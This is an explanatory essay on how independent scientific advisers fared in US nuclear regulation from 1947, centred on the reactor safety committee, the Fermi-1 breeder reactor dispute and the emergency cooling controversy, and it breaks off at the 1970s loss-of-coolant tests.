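# Independent scientific advisers in regulation run by engineers or industry: the record since 1947 and its application to AI safety

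## What advisers, engineers and regulators each do, and how influence is judged

An independent scientific adviser is a person or committee that gives technical advice, does not make the decision, and does not work for the body whose project or product is in question. Governments turn to such advisers when a technology can do serious harm and officials lack the knowledge to settle every technical point themselves. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, appointed a committee of outside experts on reactor safety in 1947. Governments have since sought outside advice on dams, earthquakes, medicines and aircraft. In the past few years, governments and the companies that build advanced AI have begun to seek outside advice on AI.

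In many of these fields, engineers make the final decision. Sometimes the deciding body is an engineering establishment, an agency or profession that designs, builds or promotes a technology and also decides whether it is safe enough. Elsewhere the regulator is legally separate from the industry but recruits many of its officials from it. Nuclear power started out differently. Johnston (2011) cites a co-author of the AEC's official history, who noted that the wartime and postwar administrations of the American programme were top-heavy with scientists and short of engineers.

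### Who does what

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes model safety standards for its member states, divides the work among three parties. Tokai University's *GSR Part 3* (2025), a set of training slides on those standards, summarizes the division. Government sets up the legal framework and an independent regulator. The regulator writes the detailed rules and enforces them. The operator, meaning whoever runs the plant, has the prime responsibility for safety. The legislature decides what the regulator may demand and how independent the regulator is. IAEA's *Establishing the Infrastructure for Radiation Safety* repeats the principle that governments must maintain that independence as well as create it.

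A legislature can change the law, a regulator can refuse a licence and an operator can shut its own plant. The adviser is a fourth party who can only inform and advise them. An adviser's standing consists of the rules and practices that oblige a decision-maker to hear the advice and that protect the adviser's post, access to information and freedom to publish.

### Why scientists and engineers read the same evidence differently

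In the 1970s the licence for General Electric's test reactor at Vallecitos, California, came up for renewal after the reactor had run for about twenty years. A new geological map had suggested a fault at the base of the hill where the reactor stood, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975, told the company to investigate. Workers dug two trenches. Some experts who examined them saw an active fault, and others saw the remains of an old landslide. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is nuclear safety a matter of differing perceptions?* recounts the dispute in a review of *The Atom and the Fault*, a book by Richard Meehan, a consulting engineer who took part in many such hearings.

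A geologist in this position asks what could happen. Displaced soil layers may record movements thousands of years old, and ground that has moved once may move again. An engineer is more likely to start with what has happened to similar plants, and with the codes and margins used in the design. Codes are written rules on materials, dimensions and testing, and margins are the extra strength designers add beyond the load they expect. Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation* notes that basic electrical and mechanical codes for nuclear plants became part of US federal regulations, with the force of law, and that industry codes tend to grow stricter as builders learn to do better.

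*Asking Powerful Public Scientists Hard Questions*, an article on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, states the engineering view bluntly. It argues that earthquake resistance is a matter of proper engineering and "not a matter that needs more science", because no earthquake has ever damaged the safety functions of a nuclear plant.

Both habits have a weakness. A good operating record is strong evidence about common events but poor evidence about rare ones. If a damaging earthquake had a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking in any year, a plant would still have a 98% chance of getting through twenty years without one, so twenty quiet years would be little evidence that the site was safe. Asking what could happen, meanwhile, has no natural stopping point. Atomic Insights' *Atom and the Fault* reports Meehan's conclusion that extra scientists and research mostly enlarged these disputes, at great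 expense, and his admission that his own firm's revenues grew with them.

Probability offers some common ground. *Imperfect science* (1997), a paper on earthquake hazards at reactors in the eastern United States, describes two large studies from the 1980s that tried to estimate how often strong shaking would occur. But a probability does not settle how much risk is too much, and Congress set no numerical limit in the law that opened nuclear power to civilian use in the 1950s.

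### Who has to prove what

When the evidence can't settle a dispute, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, the stated or assumed rule on whether someone must show danger to stop a project or show safety to proceed. At Vallecitos the regulator issued a "show cause" order, which required General Electric to prove the reactor adequately safe before running it again. That took six years, and by the time the company won its renewal, it had lost a profitable business in medical isotopes to Canadian suppliers. Under the opposite rule, the same evidence from the trenches and the same disagreement would probably have left the reactor running throughout.

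The IAEA's standards place the burden of proof on the operator. According to Tokai University's *IAEA General Safety Requirements GSR Part 4 (Rev.1)* (2025), a facility may start up only after a demonstration, to the regulator's satisfaction, that the proposed safety measures are adequate. But a regulator that already believes the design is sound may accept very little evidence, and in practice the burden then shifts to critics.

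Legislatures and courts can also reduce the proof a regulator needs before it acts. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, describes how this happened at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1970, Congress instructed the agency to protect public health from air pollution with a margin of safety. In 1976, in a case brought by the Ethyl Corporation, a federal appeals court held that the EPA could restrict industry on imperfect knowledge, since agencies "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties".

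### How officials come to share an industry's assumptions

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates, or to share its assumptions, with or without corruption. Older theories concentrated on money, in the form of bribes, budgets or the prospect of a better-paid job. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes a route that requires no bad faith. He argues that officials more readily accept the views of people who belong to their own group, have higher status, or move in the same social circles. He draws on experiments in which people sorted into groups at random or on trivial grounds trusted and rewarded members of their own group more than outsiders. He also describes a visit that staff of a new consumer protection agency paid to a large bank in 2010. A bank executive mistook one man for a member of the visiting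 team, and the man replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the bank's own regulator.

This could easily happen among engineers, because a regulator's staff and a manufacturer's staff may have learned from the same textbooks, worked to the same codes and formed the same idea of which failures are realistic. In the AEC's early years, industry's influence was fairly open. Hamblin (2023), reviewing Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk, *Safe Enough?*, writes that the commission did little to impose safety standards and often bowed to industry's preferences.

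Direct evidence for the psychological mechanism is thin, and it comes from finance. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, surveyed supervisors at two Dutch financial authorities, in a country where about half of such supervisors came from the industry. Those who had previously worked in finance identified with the sector more, and stronger identification went with worse performance of supervisory tasks. A strong professional identity as a supervisor offset the effect. The survey shows correlation but not causation, and the result may not carry over unchanged to reactors or aircraft. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that the effect is hard to prove from data, because any regulatory decision has several possible explanations.

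Regulators also have a reason to hire such people. Veltrop and de Haan point out that supervisors need the industry's expertise to understand what the industry is doing. A regulator that refused to hire any of them would have few staff who could understand it.

### What can happen to advice

Once an adviser has spoken, the advice can meet several fates:

- The decision-maker adopts it.
- The decision-maker adopts it with conditions, so that a project goes ahead with changes or limits that answer part of the concern.
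- The decision-maker defers it, usually by calling for more study while the project continues.
- Someone dilutes it, for instance by softening a warning in the summary that senior officials read.
- Someone withholds it from the decision-maker or from the public.
- The decision-maker rejects it, with or without giving reasons.
- The adviser loses the post, the access or the next appointment.

These overlap, since a long enough deferral is a rejection. Withholding can also happen without a suppressed report. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Ford, 2019) describes how outside critics who visited the AEC's laboratories were surprised to meet staff whose views were far from the commission's official position.

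The best-known removal of an adviser followed advice on weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, the AEC's General Advisory Committee advised President Truman against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the commission later revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had chaired the committee. This does not prove that he lost his clearance because of the advice, since the case against him also concerned his political associations.

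An agency can get a similar result by choosing different advisers. Jasanoff gives two examples from the EPA. In 1977 a subcommittee of the agency's Science Advisory Board was hostile to a proposed ozone standard, so the agency tried to bypass the subcommittee with an ad hoc panel led by a scientist known to favour stricter controls. In 1983 a congressional investigation disclosed a "hit list" of scientists whom EPA staff had allegedly thought too pro-environment to appoint.

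### Why agreement is a poor measure of influence

Counting how often a regulator did what its advisers recommended can mislead as a measure of their influence. In a hypothetical case, advisers favour approving 80 of 100 applications and oppose the other 20. The regulator approves all 80, and also 15 of the 20 they opposed. It has followed their advice in 85 cases out of 100, even though it overruled most of their objections.

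| Hypothetical case | Regulator approves | Regulator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers favour approval | 80 | 0 |
| Advisers oppose approval | 15 | 5 |

The regulator and its advisers agree in 85 of 100 cases, but the advice may have changed few of the outcomes. The regulator approved 95 cases, and if it would have approved those without any advice, the advice can have changed at most the 5 it refused. It may have changed fewer, because the regulator could have had its own reasons for refusing them. The advisers opposed approval in 20 cases, and the regulator refused a quarter of those.

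The ceiling of 5 holds only if the regulator leaned towards approval. If it was inclined to refuse some of the 80, favourable advice had more influence than the table shows. A count also misses the conditions a regulator attaches to an approval and the changes an applicant makes beforehand because it expects hard questions. Counts of advisory votes at the US drug regulator have the same problem. Establishing influence requires knowing what the decision-maker meant to do before the advice arrived, and drafts, minutes and earlier plans are better evidence of that than a count.

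### Should advisers be obeyed?

A scientist who is overruled has not necessarily been wronged. The best-known case for this view is Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientific committees that advise American regulatory agencies. Jasanoff, a scholar of the relations between science, law and politics, argued that such advice always mixes science with policy judgement, and that there is no line between the two until advisers and officials draw one as they work.

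Her main examples concern chemicals and cancer. An agency that wants to know whether a pesticide endangers people often has only tests on animals at high doses. To estimate the human risk, it has to make assumptions about whether a safe dose exists, how risk falls as the dose falls, and how closely people resemble the most sensitive animals. The science of the 1970s could not settle these points. Regulators chose cautious assumptions because Congress had told them to prevent harm, but someone more worried about needless regulation could have chosen others without making a scientific mistake. Writing the assumptions down did not end the argument, because each one gave critics something new to attack. The EPA's seven principles for the pesticide DDT in 1972 had become seventeen by 1975, and a White House office listed thirty-one in 1985.

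In *Judgment Under Siege*, Jasanoff (2005) summarises her earlier finding that committees worked best when they could negotiate technical and value-laden questions together and stayed answerable to the people their judgements affected.

If she is right, advisers have no general claim to obedience. Their authority is greatest on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and weaker on how much of it the public should accept. A dispute over a proposed reactor at Malibu, California, shows the difference. The geologist Barclay Kamb reported that a disturbed zone passed directly beneath the planned reactor, which was a finding within his field. About a hundred guests at a picnic for petroleum geologists, arranged by an opponent of the project, looked into some trenches and signed a petition calling the site unsafe for a nuclear plant. They were judging how much risk was acceptable as well as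 the geology.

The argument applies equally to the engineers. An official who calls a safety margin adequate has also combined a technical estimate with a view of what risk is tolerable, and so cannot dismiss advice on the grounds that only the adviser has made a value judgment. Jasanoff's position therefore fits a duty to respond better than a duty to obey. A duty to respond requires the decision-maker to answer advice in writing and give reasons for rejecting it. Written reasons let outsiders see whether the official disputed the facts or accepted them and took the risk.

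They also guard against officials relabelling an unwelcome finding as "policy" and setting it aside, an abuse that her argument might seem to invite. In a paper on the disputes over carcinogens, Jasanoff observed that all the parties drew the boundary between science and policy in ways that served their own interests. The mixture of science and policy also varies by field. Engineers can see whether a dam has failed, but nobody can identify the individual cancers that a trace of pesticide caused.

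### The cases that people remember

The well-known cases overstate how often a rejected adviser was right. After a disaster, investigators look for the person who gave warning, while rejected warnings that no disaster followed mostly stay in the files. Suppose, again hypothetically, that regulators rejected 200 warnings and disaster followed 10 of them. If historians wrote about all 10 and about 2 of the rest, disaster would appear to have borne out the advisers in 10 of 12 cases, or 83%, when the true figure was 5%. Historians seldom retell cases like Vallecitos, which had six years of argument, a renewed licence and no accident.

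The true figure would not be a fair score either. A warning about a rare event can be correct even if the event never happens. Kwak similarly argues that a bad outcome does not prove a policy was bad, because policies only change the odds. Successful advice is even harder to find in the record. The utility never built the Malibu reactor, so nobody can learn from an earthquake whether Kamb's warning prevented an accident or only deprived Los Angeles of a power station.

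## The US reactor safety committee and the Fermi reactor, 1947–1966

In June 1947 the AEC appointed outside experts to the Reactor Safeguard Committee, which judged the hazards of the reactors that the agency's laboratories and contractors wanted to build. The physicist Edward Teller, who chaired it for six years, later recalled that friends who wanted faster progress called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. The AEC's commissioners valued its frankness but kept its remit narrow. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the NRC's own history of the period, reports that the commissioners would not ask the committee how to balance safety against the rest of the atomic programme, because they believed they could not delegate that decision.

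### Trials on paper

Most industries had learned about safety from their accidents. Teller thought this was too dangerous with reactors, because a single large release of radioactive material in the wrong place could endanger a whole city. The committee therefore asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their safety equipment would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a worse plausible accident, and if they could, they judged the designer's analysis inadequate.

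The first engineer on the committee objected to its method. He told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory, and that reactors were too new for anyone to have that experience. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. He was right about how little anyone knew, but waiting for experience would have meant running reactors before anyone had judged their safety, and the committee kept its method.

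By 1951 the AEC had standardized the method in a document called the hazards summary report. The builder of each reactor had to list its known dangers, give the calculations and experiments behind every estimate, and say how much radioactive material might escape if equipment failed. The report also had to describe the site's water, weather, earthquake risk and surrounding population.

An early civilian case was the research reactor that North Carolina State College wanted on its campus. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, the college needed approval before it had a complete design, so the AEC approved the reactor in two steps. The college had to deal with the most important safety questions in the design before it could start construction, and settle the rest before the AEC would release the fuel. The reactor started up in September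 1953. The AEC later used a similar two-step procedure for the Fermi reactor, but let construction begin with major questions still open.

### The distance rule

The committee also relied on distance. Its 1950 report, WASH-3, gave a rule of thumb for the zone around a reactor in which nobody should live:

exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces. A nuclear power station turns roughly a third of that heat into electricity. A reactor with a thermal power of 300 megawatts produces 300,000 kilowatts of heat. The square root of 300,000 is about 548, and a hundredth of that gives a radius of about 5.5 miles.

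| Thermal power | Exclusion radius | Area inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 0.3 miles | 0.3 square miles |
| 300 MW | 5.5 miles | 94 square miles |
| 3,000 MW | 17.3 miles | 942 square miles |

Because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, the rule made the required empty area proportional to the reactor's power. This was manageable for small experimental reactors on government land. A 3,000-megawatt reactor, the size of many later commercial plants, would have needed an empty area nearly as large as Rhode Island. Utilities wanted their plants near the cities that used the electricity, and could hardly buy that much land there or move everyone off it.

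Their solution was the containment building, a strong, nearly airtight shell around the reactor that would hold in radioactive material after an accident. In an early example, General Electric enclosed a prototype submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, in a steel sphere 225 feet across. Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023) notes that the first commercial plants had to rely more on containment than on isolation to protect the public.

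The change from distance to containment made commercial nuclear power practical. Unlike distance, which gives some protection in any accident, a containment shell protects people only if it holds, so the committee now needed to know how violent an accident could be. This was much harder to calculate than the required distance. By 1966 the committee was asking whether a melting core could break through the containment of the largest new plants. The next section covers that dispute.

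### Pitzer's complaint

In March 1952 the chemist Kenneth Pitzer, who had recently left his post as the AEC's director of research, told an audience of chemists that the agency's advisers were holding it back. He compared the AEC to a car with a separate brake lever for every passenger. During the war, he said, engineers had built large reactors to produce plutonium in less than three years, and when experts disagreed about two approaches, the project tried both. After the war, it took six years to build a reactor that could generate electricity, and it produced only 100 kilowatts. Pitzer blamed the commission's unwillingness to build any design until all its advisers agreed that it was the best. He wanted project engineers and laboratory directors to have more authority and advisers to have less. Atomic Insights' *Kenneth Pitzer blamed AEC advisors for slow power reactor development* reproduces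 much of the New York Times report of the speech.

Pitzer mainly criticised the General Advisory Committee, which advised on the whole atomic programme, rather than Teller's group. But he also attacked the AEC's decision to hold up reactors until it acquired a remote test site in Idaho, calling it a case of caution reaching "silly extremes". He thought the AEC could have built smaller, safer reactors at the existing laboratory sites near Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, without significant risk.

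The complaint deserves to be taken seriously, because requiring every adviser to agree gives each one a veto, and no one on an advisory committee bears the consequences of delay. Pitzer also had first-hand knowledge of the programme. Still, advisers were only part of the reason for the slow start. Mazuzan and Walker write that the AEC put off major civilian projects until its weapons programme was on a sound footing, and Pitzer also blamed the government's monopoly on atomic energy. His point about Idaho looks weaker in hindsight, because the small reactor that had produced those 100 kilowatts stood at the Idaho site, and part of its core melted in 1955.

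### A breeder reactor on Lake Erie

By then the AEC had merged Teller's committee with a second group that advised on reactor sites, forming the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS History* dates the merger to July 1953 and attributes it to the overlap in the two groups' work. In 1955 the ACRS received its hardest case so far.

Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, had formed a consortium called the Power Reactor Development Company. It wanted to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, by turning uranium into plutonium. A fast breeder does this with neutrons that have not been slowed down. This design used liquid sodium to cool the core. The company named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi, and it became known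 as Fermi-1.

The most important technical question was how the core would respond to heating. In a stable reactor, rising temperature weakens the chain reaction, so a surge in power tends to limit itself. This effect is called a negative temperature coefficient. If the coefficient is positive, heat strengthens the reaction, and power can rise too fast for operators to control. The Idaho reactor, Experimental Breeder Reactor-I (EBR-I), like the Fermi reactor, was a fast breeder, and experiments had shown that its coefficient was positive under certain conditions.

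On 29 November 1955 scientists at EBR-I ran a further test. They cut the flow of coolant and slowly raised the power, knowing that the core might melt. When it was time to shut the reactor down, the operator misunderstood the signal and used a slow, motor-driven control. The chief scientist noticed and hit the fast shutdown, but part of the core melted. The incident took two seconds. Analysts later concluded that fuel rods had bowed in the heat and increased the reaction.

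The committee had already told the company in June 1955 that experiments had not confirmed its safety calculations, and that experiments would have to confirm them before such a reactor could run near a populated area. The company applied for a construction permit in January 1956, and the committee met on 3 June to consider the application.

### The letter of June 1956

Rogers McCullough, who now chaired the committee, sent its conclusions to the AEC's general manager on 6 June. The members knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach. But they found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run there without danger to the public. They also doubted that the company and the AEC could get that information before the plant was due to start, in 1959 or 1960. The committee could not say whether even a larger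 research programme would provide the answers in time.

McCullough set out what the committee wanted to know:

- whether the new reactor could have the instability seen at EBR-I, whose cause was still uncertain
- whether pieces of a melted core could fall together and restart a violent chain reaction
- whether the containment would survive such an accident

The committee recommended a new core for EBR-I, tests with mock-ups, and more effort on a larger experimental breeder, EBR-II. If containment studies could not settle the matter, it wanted the AEC to convert EBR-II into a true prototype of the Detroit plant.

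The letter was a compromise. All the committee's members had accepted its conclusions, but they differed over how likely the research was to provide the assurance they wanted. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, told AEC officials that he belonged to an optimistic minority. He thought the committee should take the most conservative position on possible dangers, and the commissioners should then decide what probability of an accident they would accept. He said he did not know whether they should issue the permit.

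In another letter, Brooks added an argument he thought the minutes had neglected. He wrote that new technologies always surprise their designers and that the surprises can be "matters of apparently trivial detail which may nevertheless seriously influence the safety" of a reactor. He argued that a prototype was useful mainly because it could reveal problems nobody had thought to investigate.

### How the AEC handled the advice

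The AEC did not publish the letter, and its existence came out almost by accident. On 28 June a House subcommittee pressed the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, over the slow progress of civilian nuclear power. He replied that the Detroit company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend, although his agency had not yet decided on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read out the ACRS's conclusions to argue for more research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson about the letter. Anderson chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC and which the agency had to keep fully informed by law.

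When Anderson asked for a copy of the letter, the other commissioners hesitated. They argued, reasonably, that advisers would become less candid if their letters went straight to Congress, and that outsiders might mistake one committee's opinion for the agency's decision. The AEC eventually sent the letter with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee sent it back. The agency also refused to give it to the governor of Michigan, where the reactor would be built, even though Harold Price, the AEC official in charge of licensing, had already given the applicant a copy in mid-June. The AEC released the letter in October and admitted that its request for confidentiality had been a mistake.

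Meanwhile the company had promised to do many of the experiments the committee wanted. Price's staff agreed that there was not yet enough information to show that the reactor could run safely, but they expected research to solve the problems in time. Price told the commissioners on 1 August that everyone agreed on what the known safety problems were and differed only in how optimistic they were about solving them.

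Murray asked McCullough whether the committee had changed its view, and McCullough said it had not. Murray then opposed the permit. The other three commissioners taking part voted for it. At Harold Vance's urging, they described the permit as "conditional", to stress that the plant could not operate until the company had answered the safety questions. They declined to mention the divided vote in the press release. The AEC issued the permit on 4 August.

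The committee had questioned whether the reactor could operate safely, and the AEC had only allowed the company to build it, so the decision did not clearly defy the committee's advice. McCullough told his colleagues a week later that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, and called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution". The AEC also adopted much of the research programme. But it did not require the company to wait for the results before building, and refusing an operating licence would be much harder once the company had spent tens of millions of dollars.

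### The reaction in Congress and the 1957 law

Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings and promised an investigation. His anger was partly political. Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted the government to build power reactors, Strauss preferred private companies, and a national election was three months away. Encouraged by Anderson and his allies, three labour unions with many members in the area petitioned for a hearing.

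The hearing opened in January 1957 and ran on and off until August. Several members of the ACRS testified under cross-examination that they still stood by their 1956 letter, although research had moved forward. Price had warned the AEC's consultants that testifying voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws. The agency later softened this warning, but by then few were willing to take the risk, and no atomic expert testified voluntarily for the unions. Mazuzan and Walker list McCullough among the witnesses as both chairman of the ACRS and Price's deputy, so the head of the outside advisers was also working for the agency they advised.

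During the hearing, the AEC signed a contract promising the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help. The agency insisted that the contract did not prejudge the case. Benjamin Sigal, the unions' lawyer, called the AEC's double role "an invitation to schizophrenia".

The Price–Anderson Act, *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957), became law that September. Its main purpose was to arrange insurance against nuclear accidents, but it also made the ACRS a statutory committee, so the AEC could no longer abolish it. The committee would have up to fifteen members with four-year terms, and it had to review and report on every application for a power reactor. The AEC had to publish each report, apart from classified material, and hold a public hearing on each application.

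The AEC had resisted much of this. Commissioner Willard Libby feared that good scientists would refuse to serve if their individual views became public. In a telephone poll late in 1956, ACRS members agreed to let Congress see certain reports, but most did not want this to become customary. These fears seem to have been exaggerated, at least about the committee's survival. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1985) contains more than 1,000 reports from the years after the law. According to its foreword, these included approvals, "often with caveats", for every plant in the country. That might mean that publication made the members less blunt, or that applicants fixed problems before the committee reported, but the reports alone are not enough to tell which.

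Under the act, the AEC still chose the committee's members and could replace them when their terms ended. It had to publish the committee's advice, but the new sections on the ACRS did not require it to respond. Commissioner Vance had suggested in 1956 that the AEC might publish its reasons when it approved a reactor against the committee's advice, but Congress did not require this.

### The courts

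The unions got a written answer after more than two years, when the AEC upheld the permit in a formal opinion in December 1958. Vance and another commissioner wrote that the ACRS's 1956 letter meant that nobody could yet guarantee the reactor's safety, but that building it would help produce the missing knowledge. They promised that the reactor would not run until the committee's questions "have been answered to the satisfaction of the Commission", which left the AEC, rather than the committee, to decide whether the answers were good enough.

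The unions argued in court that the law required the AEC to find that a reactor could operate safely before anyone started building it. The agency replied that it needed only reasonable grounds to expect this, and could leave the definitive finding for the operating licence. A federal appeals court sided with the unions in 1960, by two votes to one, and ordered construction to stop. The company obtained a stay and kept building.

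On 12 June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan reasoned for the majority that reactor technology was changing quickly and that engineers might solve, during construction, a problem that had once seemed impossible. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, writing that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The majority did not rule that Fermi-1 was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, had acknowledged in a letter to Anderson that the law left safety to the AEC, and that the agency might therefore make mistakes that nobody else could correct.

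Later events partly supported Brennan's reasoning. In October 1962 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reported that research in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had "removed" the reservations in its earlier letters. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), the committee approved operation at up to 1 megawatt and listed equipment that the plant would need or should have before it ran at high power. The committee had also been right about the timetable. The company had expected to start in 1959 or 1960, but late in 1962 it was still waiting for a licence to run at a tiny fraction of full power.

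### Did the 1966 accident prove the committee right?

On 5 October 1966, two fuel assemblies in Fermi-1's core partly melted while operators were raising the power. A piece of zirconium sheet had come loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel. The operators shut the reactor down. The accident injured nobody and released no significant amount of radioactive material outside the plant.

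The cause of the accident doesn't fit most of what the ACRS had worried about in 1956, though opponents of nuclear power have often treated the accident as proof that the committee was right. Its members had feared an unstable chain reaction like the one at EBR-I, but none occurred at Fermi-1. They had also asked whether molten fuel could collect into a mass able to restart the reaction, and whether the containment would withstand the result. Too little of the core melted to test either question.

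The loose sheet that caused the accident was connected with one of those fears. It was part of the lining on a cone designed to spread out molten fuel if the core ever melted, so that the fuel could not collect in one place. The builders had added the lining late, as an extra precaution.

Brooks's letter about surprises comes much closer to what happened. He had warned that an apparently trivial detail could affect safety, and the loose piece of lining was such a detail. But it is doubtful that the prototype he wanted would have revealed the problem. EBR-II had a different design, and even a close copy of Fermi-1 would have helped only if it had included the same late addition. The committee had also withdrawn its earlier reservations by 1962, and its members, like the company, had not foreseen the loose sheet. The accident supports their general argument for caution with a new kind of reactor,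 but it did not confirm the particular dangers they had described.

### Malibu and Bodega Bay

In two disputes on the California coast, the committee was not the most cautious party.

In 1964 the ACRS reviewed the plan for the Malibu reactor, whose site the geologist Barclay Kamb had criticised. According to Nuclear News, the committee's report was the first to raise the question of protection against a tsunami after a large earthquake. Consultants disagreed about how high the water might come. The committee said it was not prepared to settle the disagreement and called for intensive work to establish a sound figure. It also recommended placing the emergency power supply high enough to escape flooding and waterproofing its vital parts. The plant would have to be able to cool the shut-down core even if it lost its entire normal electricity supply.

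This was good advice, and it anticipated how Japan's Fukushima plant failed in 2011. But the committee concluded that the plant would be adequately protected if the applicant made these changes. The challenge that stopped the project came from local opponents, who brought geologists to the public hearing. In 1966 the licensing board ruled that the plant's design had to allow for movement of the ground beneath it. The hearing, which Congress had made compulsory in 1957, therefore mattered more at Malibu than the committee's published letter.

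The AEC's staff were stricter than its advisers about a reactor proposed for Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. The Pacific Gas and Electric Company wanted to build it on a headland close to the San Andreas fault, and had already dug a deep shaft. Government geologists examined the shaft and found a smaller fault in it. The company then proposed an unusual foundation that would let the ground shift by a couple of feet without breaking the reactor building.

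In October 1964 the ACRS accepted this solution and advised that the company could build and run the plant without undue hazard. The AEC's regulatory staff disagreed. They thought nobody had shown that such a foundation would work, and concluded that the site was unsuitable. The company withdrew its application within days. Harold Price, who headed the staff, had recommended the Fermi permit eight years earlier while major safety questions were still open.

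## The dispute over emergency cooling and the end of the Atomic Energy Commission, 1966–1979

A reactor keeps producing heat after its operators stop the chain reaction. The fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive, and their decay gives off about 7% of the reactor's full power at first and about 1% a few hours later. In a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power, 1% is 30 megawatts, so water must keep flowing through the core long after shutdown.

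In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor core escapes. The physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974) explain the danger in a chapter on the critic Daniel Ford in *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists who advise or challenge the government. The core of a large plant held about a hundred tons of uranium in tens of thousands of thin rods. Flowing water kept the rods' metal walls, the cladding, at about 600°F. Without water, the cladding would overheat and burst unless an emergency system refilled the core within a minute or so. If that system failed, they write, the core would start to melt within minutes. It would melt through the steel reactor vessel within an hour and through the concrete floor within about a day.

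The cladding was a zirconium alloy, which reacts with steam at high temperatures. The reaction gives off heat and hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. Brittle rods may shatter, and water cannot easily flow through a heap of broken fuel.

Experts trusted the containment buildings of the first, smaller reactors to hold even if the core melted. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), the second volume of the NRC's history of nuclear regulation, explains that they lost this confidence in the mid-1960s as reactors grew larger. The larger reactors produced more heat after shutdown, but manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. A molten core might sink through the foundations, which became known as the "China syndrome", or cause an explosion that cracked the building. Protecting the public now depended on preventing a meltdown, and therefore on emergency cooling systems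 that nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

### The letter that the ACRS held back

In the summer of 1966 the ACRS was reviewing two large reactors, Dresden 3 south-west of Chicago and Indian Point 2 on the Hudson River north of New York City. Members asked what would happen if the core melted, and neither manufacturer had a satisfactory answer. General Electric agreed to add a system that would flood Dresden's core. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the Indian Point vessel, but did not regard it as a proven safeguard.

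The committee decided to approve both plants with improved cooling and to send the AEC a general warning. Its draft letter asked for more reliable emergency cooling, and for designs that could survive a melted core if the cooling failed. The committee wanted both well advanced within two years. On 8 September the commissioners asked the committee to withhold the letter. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, feared that it would harm the industry, and Indian Point already faced some local opposition. He offered to set up a task force instead.

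Some members objected because they had approved the two plants on the understanding that the letter would go out. But the committee gave way because its members liked the idea of a task force and worried that the industry would think them capricious or hostile to reactors. In October they sent a list of research priorities, with core melting and emergency cooling at the top. The 1957 statute required the AEC to publish the committee's report on each application, but this warning was about large reactors in general, so the committee could agree to keep it private.

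The AEC's regulatory staff had reasons to go more slowly: they thought a core melt very unlikely and opposed putting large reactors in cities for the foreseeable future. The committee was more open to urban reactors, so it had more reason to want designs that could survive a melt. Walker adds that the staff also felt pressure to avoid delaying licences during a boom in reactor orders.

William Ergen, a safety expert from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the task force. Six of his eleven colleagues came from industry, and the other five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded. Ergen told the ACRS that this membership might make the report too optimistic. He and a minority of the group considered publishing a dissent, because they thought many of the conclusions rested more on judgement than on fact. They dropped the idea after the others agreed to some changes.

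The AEC had asked for the report within about two months, but it took a year. In October 1967 the task force publicly acknowledged, for the first time in an official report, that a melted core might breach the containment. It also concluded that existing cooling systems were adequate, and recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could survive a meltdown. The AEC's press release on the report gave no indication of the findings.

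In February 1968 the ACRS wrote to Seaborg that the task force had done valuable work but offered little on new designs, and again asked for a vigorous research programme. The regulatory staff also wanted a study of designs that could withstand a core melt. Milton Shaw, the engineer who ran the AEC's reactor development division and controlled its safety research, ignored these appeals. The committee had won better cooling systems at individual plants, but the AEC had put off the committee's larger request for research.

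### The tests of 1970–71

The AEC's main safety experiment was the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, in which researchers would deliberately open the pipes of a small reactor in Idaho. In 1965 they expected to run the final test early in 1969. By 1970 Shaw's division did not expect to start the tests with a nuclear core until late 1974.

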